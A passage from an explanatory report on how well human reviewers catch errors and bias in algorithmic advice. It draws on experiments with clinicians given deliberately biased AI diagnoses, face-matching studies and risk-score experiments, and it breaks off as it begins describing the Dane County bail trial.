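- self-control, which includes being able to keep paying attention;
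- intentions that fit the role.

If the organisation ignores a reviewer's rejections, the reviewer has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options". Time affects both knowledge and attention. A judge could find out about a defendant's stay in hospital, but with only three minutes for the hearing, may in practice have no more information than the model received. The condition about intentions matters particularly for bias, because a reviewer whose own prejudice matches the model's bias does not want to correct it.

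### Why rare errors are easy to miss

As a model improves, its reviewer sees fewer errors and may become worse at noticing them. Psychologists call a similar pattern in visual search the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared half the time, 16% when it appeared 10% of the time and 30% when it appeared 1% of the time.

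Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in the normal work, where cancer was rare, than in that session.

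Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that there was no target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other things. In effect, they required more evidence before reporting a target. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower. The shift was larger when researchers told people after every trial whether they had been right, and in one face-matching experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only with feedback. Most face examiners and radiologists get no such feedback, which suggests that laboratory results may exaggerate the problem in real work.

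If the effect carries over to reviewing a model, its direction depends on what is rare. True matches are rare on an operator's candidate list, so the effect should make the operator reject more candidates, which protects innocent people. The investigating officer then receives a single match that the operator has approved, and may find that such matches are nearly always right. False matches would then be rare for the officer, who would be more likely to miss them.

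Research on automation suggests the same. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people noticed more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, though even then they detected errors less well than people doing the task manually. A better model can still let fewer errors through, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In the laboratory experiment, 1,000 trials would have produced about 35 missed targets when targets were common and only 3 when they were rare. But an organisation cannot assume that reviewers will catch the same share of a better model's errors as they did of the old model's. In the example with groups A and B, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50% in both groups would raise the difference from 60 uncaught errors to 150, while leaving the ratio at 4.

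A visible failure may restore a reviewer's attention, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for them) whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects when the task came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though these numbers are small. Participants who missed a defect often remained highly confident, so they had no reason to look again.

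### Hiding group membership from the model

A common proposal for making a model fairer is to withhold information such as sex or race from it. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses a formal model to show that this works less well when a person with mistaken beliefs makes the final decision. Disparity here means the difference between decisions about two people who are alike except for their group, not a difference in error rates.

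Suppose a doctor estimates how severe an illness is on a 100-point scale. The doctor believes it is 10 points more severe in men than in women with otherwise identical records, but the true difference is 2 points. The hospital has data on 24 earlier patients, half of them men, and a simple model that predicts severity by averaging their scores.

If the model does not use patients' sex, it gives the doctor one average for all 24 patients. The doctor can learn from this average that their estimates are too high or too low in general. They then move the estimates for men and women by the same amount, so the 10-point gap between the sexes does not change.

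If the model uses sex, the doctor sees an average for men or for women, depending on the patient, and can correct each estimate separately. How far the doctor moves depends on how much the data can be trusted compared with the doctor's existing belief. In Gillis and colleagues' simplest case, the weight on the data is:

(n/2)τ² ÷ (σ² + (n/2)τ²)

Here n is the number of earlier patients, σ is how widely individual patients vary, and τ is how unsure the doctor is about each group's average. With 24 patients, σ = 10 and τ = 5, this comes to 300 ÷ 400, or three quarters. The expected gap in the doctor's decisions is then a quarter of 10 plus three quarters of 2, or 4 points.

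| Who decides | Gap if the model ignores sex | Gap if the model uses sex |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 0 | 2 |
| The doctor, with the model's advice | 10 | 4 |

Without any advice, the gap would also be 10 points. Hiding sex from the model removes the gap if the hospital applies the output automatically. If the doctor decides, the gap stays as wide as it would be without advice, and two and a half times as wide as with advice that uses sex. With more data, the sex-specific advice would bring the gap close to the true 2 points. A hospital that deleted sex from its software in response to the US rule on patient care decision support tools could make treatment more unequal, even though the software would look fairer.

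The result depends on the doctor being mistaken but open to evidence. Advice will not change the mind of a doctor with a fixed conviction, and may not help one who is hostile to one group. The result also depends on the data being unbiased. If the hospital's records understated how ill women were, separate averages would pass that error on to the doctor. Gillis and colleagues add that the conclusion might change with a different measure of fairness.

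Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people guessed other people's scores on a maths test, using the average score of earlier test-takers as advice. When participants saw one average for men and women combined, they guessed that women had done worse, although women had done better. When they saw a separate average for each sex, the gap in their guesses was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers call these results preliminary, and weighted the test-takers to match the population they came from.

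Participants seem to have misunderstood how education relates to maths scores in each sex, rather than simply believing that women are worse at maths. Among men and women with the same mix of ages and education, participants who saw the combined average rated the sexes about equally. Seeing separate averages for men and women widened the gap in favour of women, which made the guesses more accurate but less equal. The summary of a talk that Gillis (2025) gave under the same title is less tentative than the paper, describing the experiment as confirmation that leaving out protected characteristics can have unintended consequences for fairness.

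## Experiments with clinicians given biased advice

Gillis and colleagues' participants guessed strangers' maths scores, and the advice they saw was accurate. Other researchers have given clinicians advice about patients, some of it deliberately wrong. Most of these experiments use vignettes, which are short written or filmed descriptions of a patient. The researchers know the correct answer and control the advice, so they can measure things that hospital records rarely contain, such as how often doctors follow wrong advice.

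Many of the experiments plant errors that could affect any patient and measure how far doctors' accuracy falls. This gives some idea of how often doctors catch errors, but not of whether they catch them equally often for every group. To test for group bias, an experiment must compare patients from different groups or give advice that treats the groups differently, and preferably do both.

### A biased model for respiratory failure

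In December 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to breathe well enough. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure, or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

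Each clinician judged two patients unaided and then six with a model's estimates, three from an ordinary model and three from a biased one. According to the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a registration record for the trial, the biased model came in three versions, and each clinician saw only one of them:

- one always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older;
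- one always gave a high likelihood of heart failure if the patient had a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual definition of obesity;
- one always gave a high likelihood of COPD if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

Each version gave ordinary estimates for the other two conditions. The COPD version imitated a technical flaw rather than bias against a group of people. A real model might have a similar flaw if its estimates varied with the make of the scanner.

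Half the clinicians also saw an explanation with each estimate, a heat map that coloured the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on most. Accuracy here is the share of all the clinicians' assessments that were correct, with three assessments per patient.

| Advice | Accuracy | Change from no advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
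| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased model reduced diagnostic accuracy by far more than the ordinary model improved it. The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, but the 95% confidence interval for that improvement runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have had no effect, although a modest benefit is possible. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* reports that clinicians also chose the correct treatment less often, falling from 70.3% of the time without AI to 55.1% with the biased model, whether or not it came with explanations.

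These figures measure accuracy, not disparities between groups. However, The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, reports that most of the loss in accuracy when the model gave no explanations was in specificity, the share of people without a condition whom the clinician correctly clears. This means clinicians diagnosed more conditions that patients did not have. Two versions of the model raised extra false alarms only about older patients or patients with obesity, so clinicians who followed those alarms would have repeated the bias against the same groups.

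### Why the heat maps did not expose the bias

The researchers built the biased pneumonia model by training it to predict a patient's age from the X-ray, then presented its output to clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the ordinary model's heat map coloured relevant areas of the lung, while the biased model's highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

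To do so, a clinician had to see that the colour was in the wrong place, conclude that the model was not assessing pneumonia, and discount its estimate. The map did not show patients' age. A clinician who noticed the coloured bones might have taken them for a quirk of the display, and three biased cases were too few for clinicians to infer a rule about everyone over 80.

Two thirds of participants also did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, so they had no particular reason to look for bias. The researchers offered other possible reasons, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive: clinicians may need more training and experience with explanations, and images may be a poor way to describe what a model is doing. A sentence such as "this estimate depends mainly on the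 patient's age" might have worked better, but the trial did not include one. The result is a reason for caution about the FDA's reliance on reviewable reasoning, at least where the reasoning is presented as an image.

### An instruction or a flag

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested group bias more directly. They recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 people without clinical expertise, for an online experiment in 2021. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent.

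The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as White or Black, and whether it said he was Muslim or did not mention religion. This is a strong design for measuring bias because different participants could see the same call with a different identity, so any consistent difference in decisions must come from the man's identity rather than the details of the emergency.

One group of participants received no AI advice. The others saw advice from a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for Black or Muslim men. Training the model further on 2,000 short sentences was enough to create the bias. The researchers also varied the wording of the advice. Some participants saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a message only if the model had flagged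 the call for risk of violence.

Adam and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. If clinicians would call the police for 40% of White men, for example, an odds ratio of 1.54 means they would do so for about 51% of Black men in the same situation. The results for clinicians were:

| Advice | Police for Black men, compared with White | Police for Muslim men, compared with no religion mentioned | Police when the model advised it, compared with when it did not |
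|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Clinicians showed no significant bias against Black or Muslim men without advice, but became significantly more likely to send the police to both groups when given biased instructions. They followed the biased instructions about as readily as the unbiased ones, so they do not seem to have noticed anything wrong. The non-experts reacted similarly, with odds ratios of 1.55 for Black men and 1.72 for Muslim men, so clinical experience gave no clear protection against biased advice.

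With biased flags, neither disparity was statistically significant. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags leave people enough room to use their own judgement, and recommend that hospitals test the wording of advice as well as the model. Changing the wording would be cheap, but the evidence for it is weaker than the lack of significance suggests. For Black men, the 95% confidence interval with biased flags is 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found with instructions, so the experiment cannot rule out that flags left that disparity unchanged. The evidence is better for Muslim men, where the interval is 0.53 to 1.18.

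It is also unclear how the flags worked. Clinicians who saw biased flags were no more likely to send the police to a flagged caller than to an unflagged one. They may have avoided the model's bias by ignoring the model, in which case it gave them no benefit. More encouragingly, clinicians may be able to tell good flags from bad ones, since they did follow the unbiased flags to some extent. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, they might have followed a model with a subtler bias. The difference between clinicians' responses to the two kinds of flag is also only borderline statistically significant, judging by a rough calculation from the published intervals.

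Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of the participants' own bias. The summaries stated the man's identity outright, in phrases such as "he is a practicing Muslim", which may have made participants more careful. A name, an accent or a photograph might have produced a disparity even without advice.

### Fair advice on skin disease

Doctors can also have disparities of their own, which a fair model might help reduce. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, along with other doctors, from 39 countries. The doctors viewed photographs from a set of 364 images of 46 skin diseases and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The main analysis covers the first ten images diagnosed by each of the 296 dermatologists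 and 350 primary care physicians who completed at least ten and passed an attention check.

After each answer, a model suggested its own diagnosis if it differed from the doctor's. The doctor could make the suggestion their leading diagnosis, add it to the list or ignore it. They then saw the correct answer. The model's leading diagnosis was correct for 47% of images, and its accuracy was very similar across skin tones. Some doctors instead saw suggestions from an artificially improved version with 84% accuracy, which the researchers made by correcting 65% of the original's mistakes. The doctors knew that the model was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong.

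Advice from the ordinary model improved accuracy. On the eight main diseases, which made up 78% of the images, the share of correct leading diagnoses rose from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary care physicians. The share of lists that included the correct diagnosis in any position rose from 37% to 60% for dermatologists and from 17% to 47% for primary care physicians. The starting figures were low partly because the doctors had only a single photograph, had no answer options to choose from, and could not ask the patient questions.

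Without advice, primary care physicians' leading diagnoses were about three percentage points less accurate for dark skin than for light skin. The ordinary model's advice widened this gap by five points. Groh and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in the gap for dermatologists.

Patients with dark skin probably still benefited. If primary care physicians' accuracy rose by nine points overall and the gap grew by five, their accuracy on dark skin must have risen by at least four points. As with false positives, whether this counts as progress depends on whether the remaining harm or equal treatment matters more.

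The model was about equally accurate for both groups, so its errors were not the cause. Groh and colleagues suggest that its advice prompts doctors to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out in dark skin. The rash from Lyme disease, for example, is typically a red or pink bullseye on light skin, but may look brown, black or purple on darker skin. Other results fit this explanation. Primary care physicians who said most or all of their patients were White were seven points less accurate for dark skin than for light skin, counting all three of their initial diagnoses. But Groh and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, for instance by training some doctors to diagnose diseases in dark skin before showing them the advice.

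The doctors were much better at resisting wrong advice than those in Jabbour's trial. When the model was wrong, they replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. When none of their own diagnoses was right, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time, and primary care physicians did so 14% of the time. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may have helped, and so may seeing the correct answer afterwards, but all participants did both, so the experiment cannot separate the effects. The figures combine all skin tones, so they do not show whether doctors resisted wrong advice equally well for light and dark skin.

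The order of the three buttons did vary. When the button for replacing the leading diagnosis was at the bottom instead of the top, doctors used it less, and dermatologists' leading diagnoses with the model's help were 12 points less accurate. Since such a small change in layout made that much difference, results from one product may not apply to another.

Primary care physicians were also 4.4 points more likely to refer a patient with dark skin to a dermatologist. Reviewers who recognise the limits of their knowledge can pass a case on, so some of the missed diagnoses might not have been final in practice. Referral is an incomplete safeguard, though, because both primary care physicians and dermatologists said they would order a biopsy less often for dark skin in cases of cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a potentially life-threatening cancer.

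### Chest pain in a White man and a Black woman

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) also tested advice that did not favour either group. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, and both actors read the same script. The physicians also saw the results of a heart tracing and answered four multiple-choice questions about the urgency of the case, the patient's risk and treatment. After each answer, they received advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer. For two questions, everyone saw the same prepared response. For the other two, they could ask GPT-4 whatever they wanted.

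| | White man | Black woman | Difference in accuracy | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4's advice | 47% correct | 63% correct | 16 points | 1.4 |
| After GPT-4's advice | 65% correct | 80% correct | 15 points | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points for both patients, and Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. However, the relative gap in errors widened. Physicians made about 1.4 times as many errors for the White man as for the Black woman before the advice, and about 1.8 times as many afterwards. The ratio rose because the total number of errors fell while the absolute gap hardly changed.

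With 25 physicians for each patient, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in the gap in either direction. The direction of the original gap was also unexpected, because physicians did better for the Black woman, whereas an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them over video, or that bias in medical decisions may not be consistent.

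GPT-4's advice was more useful than it might be in a clinic because the researchers gave the model a written summary of the heart tracing, which it could not view at the time. The summary stated a subtle abnormality that many physicians may have overlooked. Goh and colleagues doubt that this explains the improvement, because the patient's risk category would have been the same either way. They also queried GPT-4 repeatedly, with and without the patient's race and sex, and its suggestions remained similar. The physicians were therefore correcting their own mistakes with help from a mostly reliable model, rather than checking a biased one, so the trial provides little evidence of what they would have done if GPT-4 had treated the two patients differently.

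### Wrong answers from language models

More recent trials have given physicians faulty advice from language models, but the errors were ordinary ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from vignettes. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. According to MedPath, which reproduces the trial's registration, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

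Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the faulty advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These scores average all six cases, but the faulty advice contained planted errors in only three. If it did no harm in the other three, it lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it was wrong. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of physicians in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors. The result is discouraging for laws that rely on training or on reviewers' awareness of automation bias. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

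Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six patients with optional advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

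The cues showed physicians where to look, which is sensible when reviewers have little time. They might be less effective against group bias. Different language models are trained on much of the same medical writing, and if that writing understates the pain of Black patients, for example, all three models could rate a biased recommendation as sound. A green light would then make the physician less likely to question it.

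Long experience only partly protects clinicians against ordinary errors in AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review reports that wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

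These results matter for bias even though the experiments did not compare groups of patients. If reviewers catch few errors of any kind, they will miss most of the extra errors a biased model makes for the group it disadvantages.

Language models sometimes give different advice for different groups. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes a large study in which models' recommendations for patients with the same condition varied with characteristics such as race, income and housing. The models recommended urgent care or mental health assessments more often for some groups, including when these were not clinically necessary. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a way to measure such differences. The researchers repeatedly gave models the same pain cases, changing only the patient's race and sex, or in some tests only the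 name. They then compared any difference between groups with the random variation in a model's answers to the same question.

Both of these studies tested the models without clinicians. Published trials that give clinicians demographically biased advice from a current language model are hard to find, and Adam and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 may still be the closest. Researchers could easily reuse its design by putting the differences that such tests reveal into the advice for otherwise identical patients and measuring how much of each difference remains in the physicians' decisions.

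### What vignettes leave out

Vignettes are useful because researchers can randomly assign a patient's race or a model's error, which would be unethical or impractical with real patients. Records of real decisions, including doctors' use of a biased care-management algorithm, lack this control but involve real consequences. A wrong answer to a vignette harms no patient, so some participants may take less care than they would on a ward, while others may take more because they know researchers will score their answers.

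Human review probably works less well under a normal clinical workload than in these experiments. The physicians in the 2025 Pakistani trial had an average of more than 12 minutes for each patient, far longer than a radiologist often spends on a plain chest X-ray. In an editorial on Jabbour's trial, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Rohan Khera and colleagues at Yale wrote that time pressure was likely to compound errors from automation bias.

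The planted errors were also unusually common. Half the cases in the faulty arm of the Pakistani trial contained one, as did 12 of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study. A hospital would probably stop using a model that failed so often. Research on visual search suggests that reviewers are worse at noticing rare errors, so they may catch a smaller share in practice than in these trials. Spotting one bad recommendation could also have made participants suspicious and helped them find the next.

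An hour-long experiment cannot show how reviewers change over months of working with the same model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the software or started checking its output less carefully, and the rejection rate alone cannot distinguish the two. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none, so a patient's protection from a false alarm may depend on which radiologist reads the scan.

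Finally, a clinician can learn more from a patient than from a vignette. A doctor who doubts a model's estimate of pneumonia can listen to the patient's chest, ask how the illness began, or order another test. These checks could raise the catch rate well above what the experiments found. They could also widen a disparity if doctors examine some patients more thoroughly than others. Most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written vignettes or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. Some experiments come closer to practice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians assessed six simulated sepsis patients in a mock intensive care unit, with a mannequin to examine and an experimenter playing the nurse.

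Results from real clinics may differ from those with vignettes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians who saw patients with help from a chatbot called PreA with physicians who worked without it. The researchers found no significant differences between the two groups' notes on history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and took this as evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also have looked alike if some physicians had copied assessments that mostly matched what they would have written anyway.

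## Experiments with face examiners, lay participants and judges

A face examiner often has little evidence beyond the pictures the software has already compared, whereas a doctor can examine the patient. Face matching is therefore a hard test of whether a person can correct a model from the same evidence. Judges are closer to the doctor's position, because they hear things about a defendant that a risk score leaves out. The evidence on judges also includes a randomised trial in a working court in Dane County, Wisconsin, which avoids the main weakness of vignettes.

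### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) modelled its test on the checks that Australian passport staff make for fraud. Commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces most similar to the one on a new application. Participants had 18 seconds to decide whether any of the eight showed the applicant and, if so, which one. In half of the lists, the researchers had replaced one face with a photograph of the applicant, typically taken six to ten years earlier.

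| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Half of the lists did not contain the applicant, so answering "not there" every time would have given a score of 50%, slightly higher than the passport officers' score. These officers averaged eight years in the job and checked such lists as part of their work. Those with longer service did no better. Individual scores among the passport staff, including the examiners, ranged from 20% to 85%.

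The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was in the list, they were as likely as everyone else to answer wrongly that nobody matched. In a police search, avoiding wrong picks would protect innocent people more than avoiding misses would, since a wrong pick can lead to an arrest. But only seven examiners took part, and White and colleagues could not tell whether training, feedback from coworkers or natural ability explained the examiners' scores.

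The task is hard because the software has already removed the easy cases. In an older experiment that White and colleagues cite, people chose from line-ups of ten photographs put together by researchers, and made errors 30% of the time. The long gap between photographs explains some of the difference, but people also did badly on lists that didn't include the applicant, where the gap can't matter. White and colleagues suggest that the wrong faces were more convincing because the software had chosen them from a large database. The UK's national police database is many times larger, so its lookalikes could be even closer.

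Police operators may have far more than 18 seconds, which should help. In other ways the test was easier than real work. Half the lists in the test contained a true match, but true matches are much rarer when passport staff look for fraud. The photographs had also all passed passport quality checks, unlike a still from a shop's security camera.

### Whose lookalikes are closest

People are usually worse at telling apart faces from racial groups they have less experience with, which psychologists call the other-race effect. If the software has the same weakness, human review will increase the ratio between the groups' error rates.

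White and colleagues afterwards compared the results for 587 Caucasian and 133 non-Caucasian applicants, although they had not set out to study this. To their surprise, participants were more accurate for the non-Caucasian faces, at 52.3% against 48.1%, mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces. This may be because about three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had many more photographs from which to find a close lookalike for a Caucasian applicant.

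If this explanation is right, a police database could produce the opposite result. Where the police have arrested members of one group disproportionately, the software has more of their photographs to search, and the innocent candidates it returns from that group will look more like the suspect. The reviewer would then make more mistakes about that group, even if the software and the reviewer were equally good with faces from every group. However, White and colleagues did not test this explanation, and "non-Caucasian" covers several groups whose results may differ.

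The clearest group difference in their work concerns age. In a separate experiment, 36 students answered correctly for 45% of adults aged 40 to 47 but only 39% of children, although the children's older photographs had been taken more recently than the adults'. Children's faces change quickly, which makes them difficult for software as well. A reviewer therefore protects children less well than adults from the software's mistakes, for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

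### When people know the verdict

Participants in the passport test knew that software had chosen the faces, but the software did not indicate which one to pick. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied how seeing a verdict affects reviewers. They gave volunteers in Maryland a paper questionnaire with 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343 people. For each pair, volunteers rated how certain they were that the photographs showed the same person or different people.

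One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of the volunteers in these groups saw one label and half saw the other, which isolates the effect of the label. The labels were therefore right only half the time, but the volunteers did not know that.

| Label | Accepted as the same person when it was | Accepted as the same person when it was not | Overall accuracy |
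|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 75% |

Volunteers' overall accuracy hardly changed, but the kind of mistake they made did. A "same person" label made them more likely to accept a pair as a match, whether or not it was one.

To find out why, Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the amount of evidence a person demands before saying yes. Let H be the share of true matches a person accepts and F the share of false ones. The two measures are:

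d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means that the person demands a closer resemblance. d′ was 1.39 without labels, 1.24 with "same person" labels and 1.38 with "different people" labels, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. But c was 0.05 with "same person" labels and 0.27 with "different people" labels, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

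The volunteers were therefore comparing the faces about as well as before, but had changed how much resemblance they required. The low-prevalence effect works in a similar way. Telling people to look more carefully may not help much, since inattention does not seem to have been the problem. Scepticism about the source did not help either. When asked whether they trusted the source to identify a person, 18% of those told it was human said no, compared with 8% of those told it was a computer, yet both sources shifted the answers by the same amount.

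Without a label, volunteers declined to accept 81% of the pairs that showed different people. When a label wrongly called them the same person, they declined 75%. In the earlier example, this drop in the catch rate for false matches would widen the difference between groups A and B from 57 uncaught errors to 75 and leave the ratio at 4, assuming that reviewers resist the label equally well for both groups.

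The experiment cannot test that assumption. The effect was consistent among volunteers of different ages, sexes and races, but these volunteers were the reviewers, not the people in the photographs. Some of the pairs showed African-American faces, but 12 pairs are too few for a good comparison of catch rates by race. Howard and colleagues recommend larger and more diverse sets of faces for this purpose. They also warn that people and algorithms may rely on similar facial features, in which case people will find the algorithm's errors the hardest to see.

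Mueller (2024) notes in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* that face recognition systems sometimes make mistakes that are obvious to people. But people don't always correct even these. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave participants the decisions of a simulated recognition system. This advice made participants more accurate, but never as accurate as the system alone. In one version, the system was wrong only about pairs that people find easy (human accuracy above 89%). Participants often failed to correct those errors, and they also overruled many of the system's correct decisions.

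This fits the broader finding of the review *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Like most of the face-matching experiments, the review covers overall performance and does not show whether the remaining errors fall on one group.

### Combining separate judgements

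The label in Howard's experiment swayed volunteers because they saw it before they had decided. An alternative is to collect the two judgements separately and combine them afterwards. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested this with a difficult set of face pairs. Their participants included forensic examiners, who write reports for courts; facial reviewers, who make quicker decisions on matters such as visa applications; and "super-recognisers", who have a natural gift for recognising faces. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) compares super-recognisers to specialists used by the Metropolitan Police in London.

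All three groups were more accurate than fingerprint examiners and students, though individual scores varied widely. The best algorithm was about as accurate as the examiners. When Phillips and colleagues averaged one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's, the result was more accurate than the average of two examiners' ratings. An examiner and an algorithm seem to make the same mistakes less often than two examiners do, so averaging cancels more of their errors.

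This is the most encouraging result for face review, but it concerns only accuracy. If both the examiner and the algorithm rate strangers from one group as too similar, their average rating will also be too high. Most police searches also don't average independent ratings, since the people who check a match already know that the software selected it.

### Lay people with a risk score

In face-matching experiments, the researchers know the right answer. A risk score predicts future behavior, and two people can reasonably disagree about how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail. Researchers can still test whether a score influences people in the same way for every group.

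Green, who surveyed the oversight policies, ran such a test with Yiling Chen in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked people recruited online to read short profiles of real defendants and predict how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score. These participants' predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the score's.

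The score also led participants to raise their estimates more for Black defendants and lower them more for White defendants. People who respond to a score this way can create a disparity between the groups even if the score itself is unbiased.

The weakness is that the participants had no legal training, had never met the defendant, and knew that nobody would go to jail because of what they wrote. A judge might be more careful or have firmer prejudices.

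### How the Dane County trial worked

When the police arrest someone in Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides at a first hearing whether to require cash bail or a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court and requires no payment. The researchers mostly call the commissioner a judge. Some people pay cash bail and go free, but those who cannot pay stay in jail.

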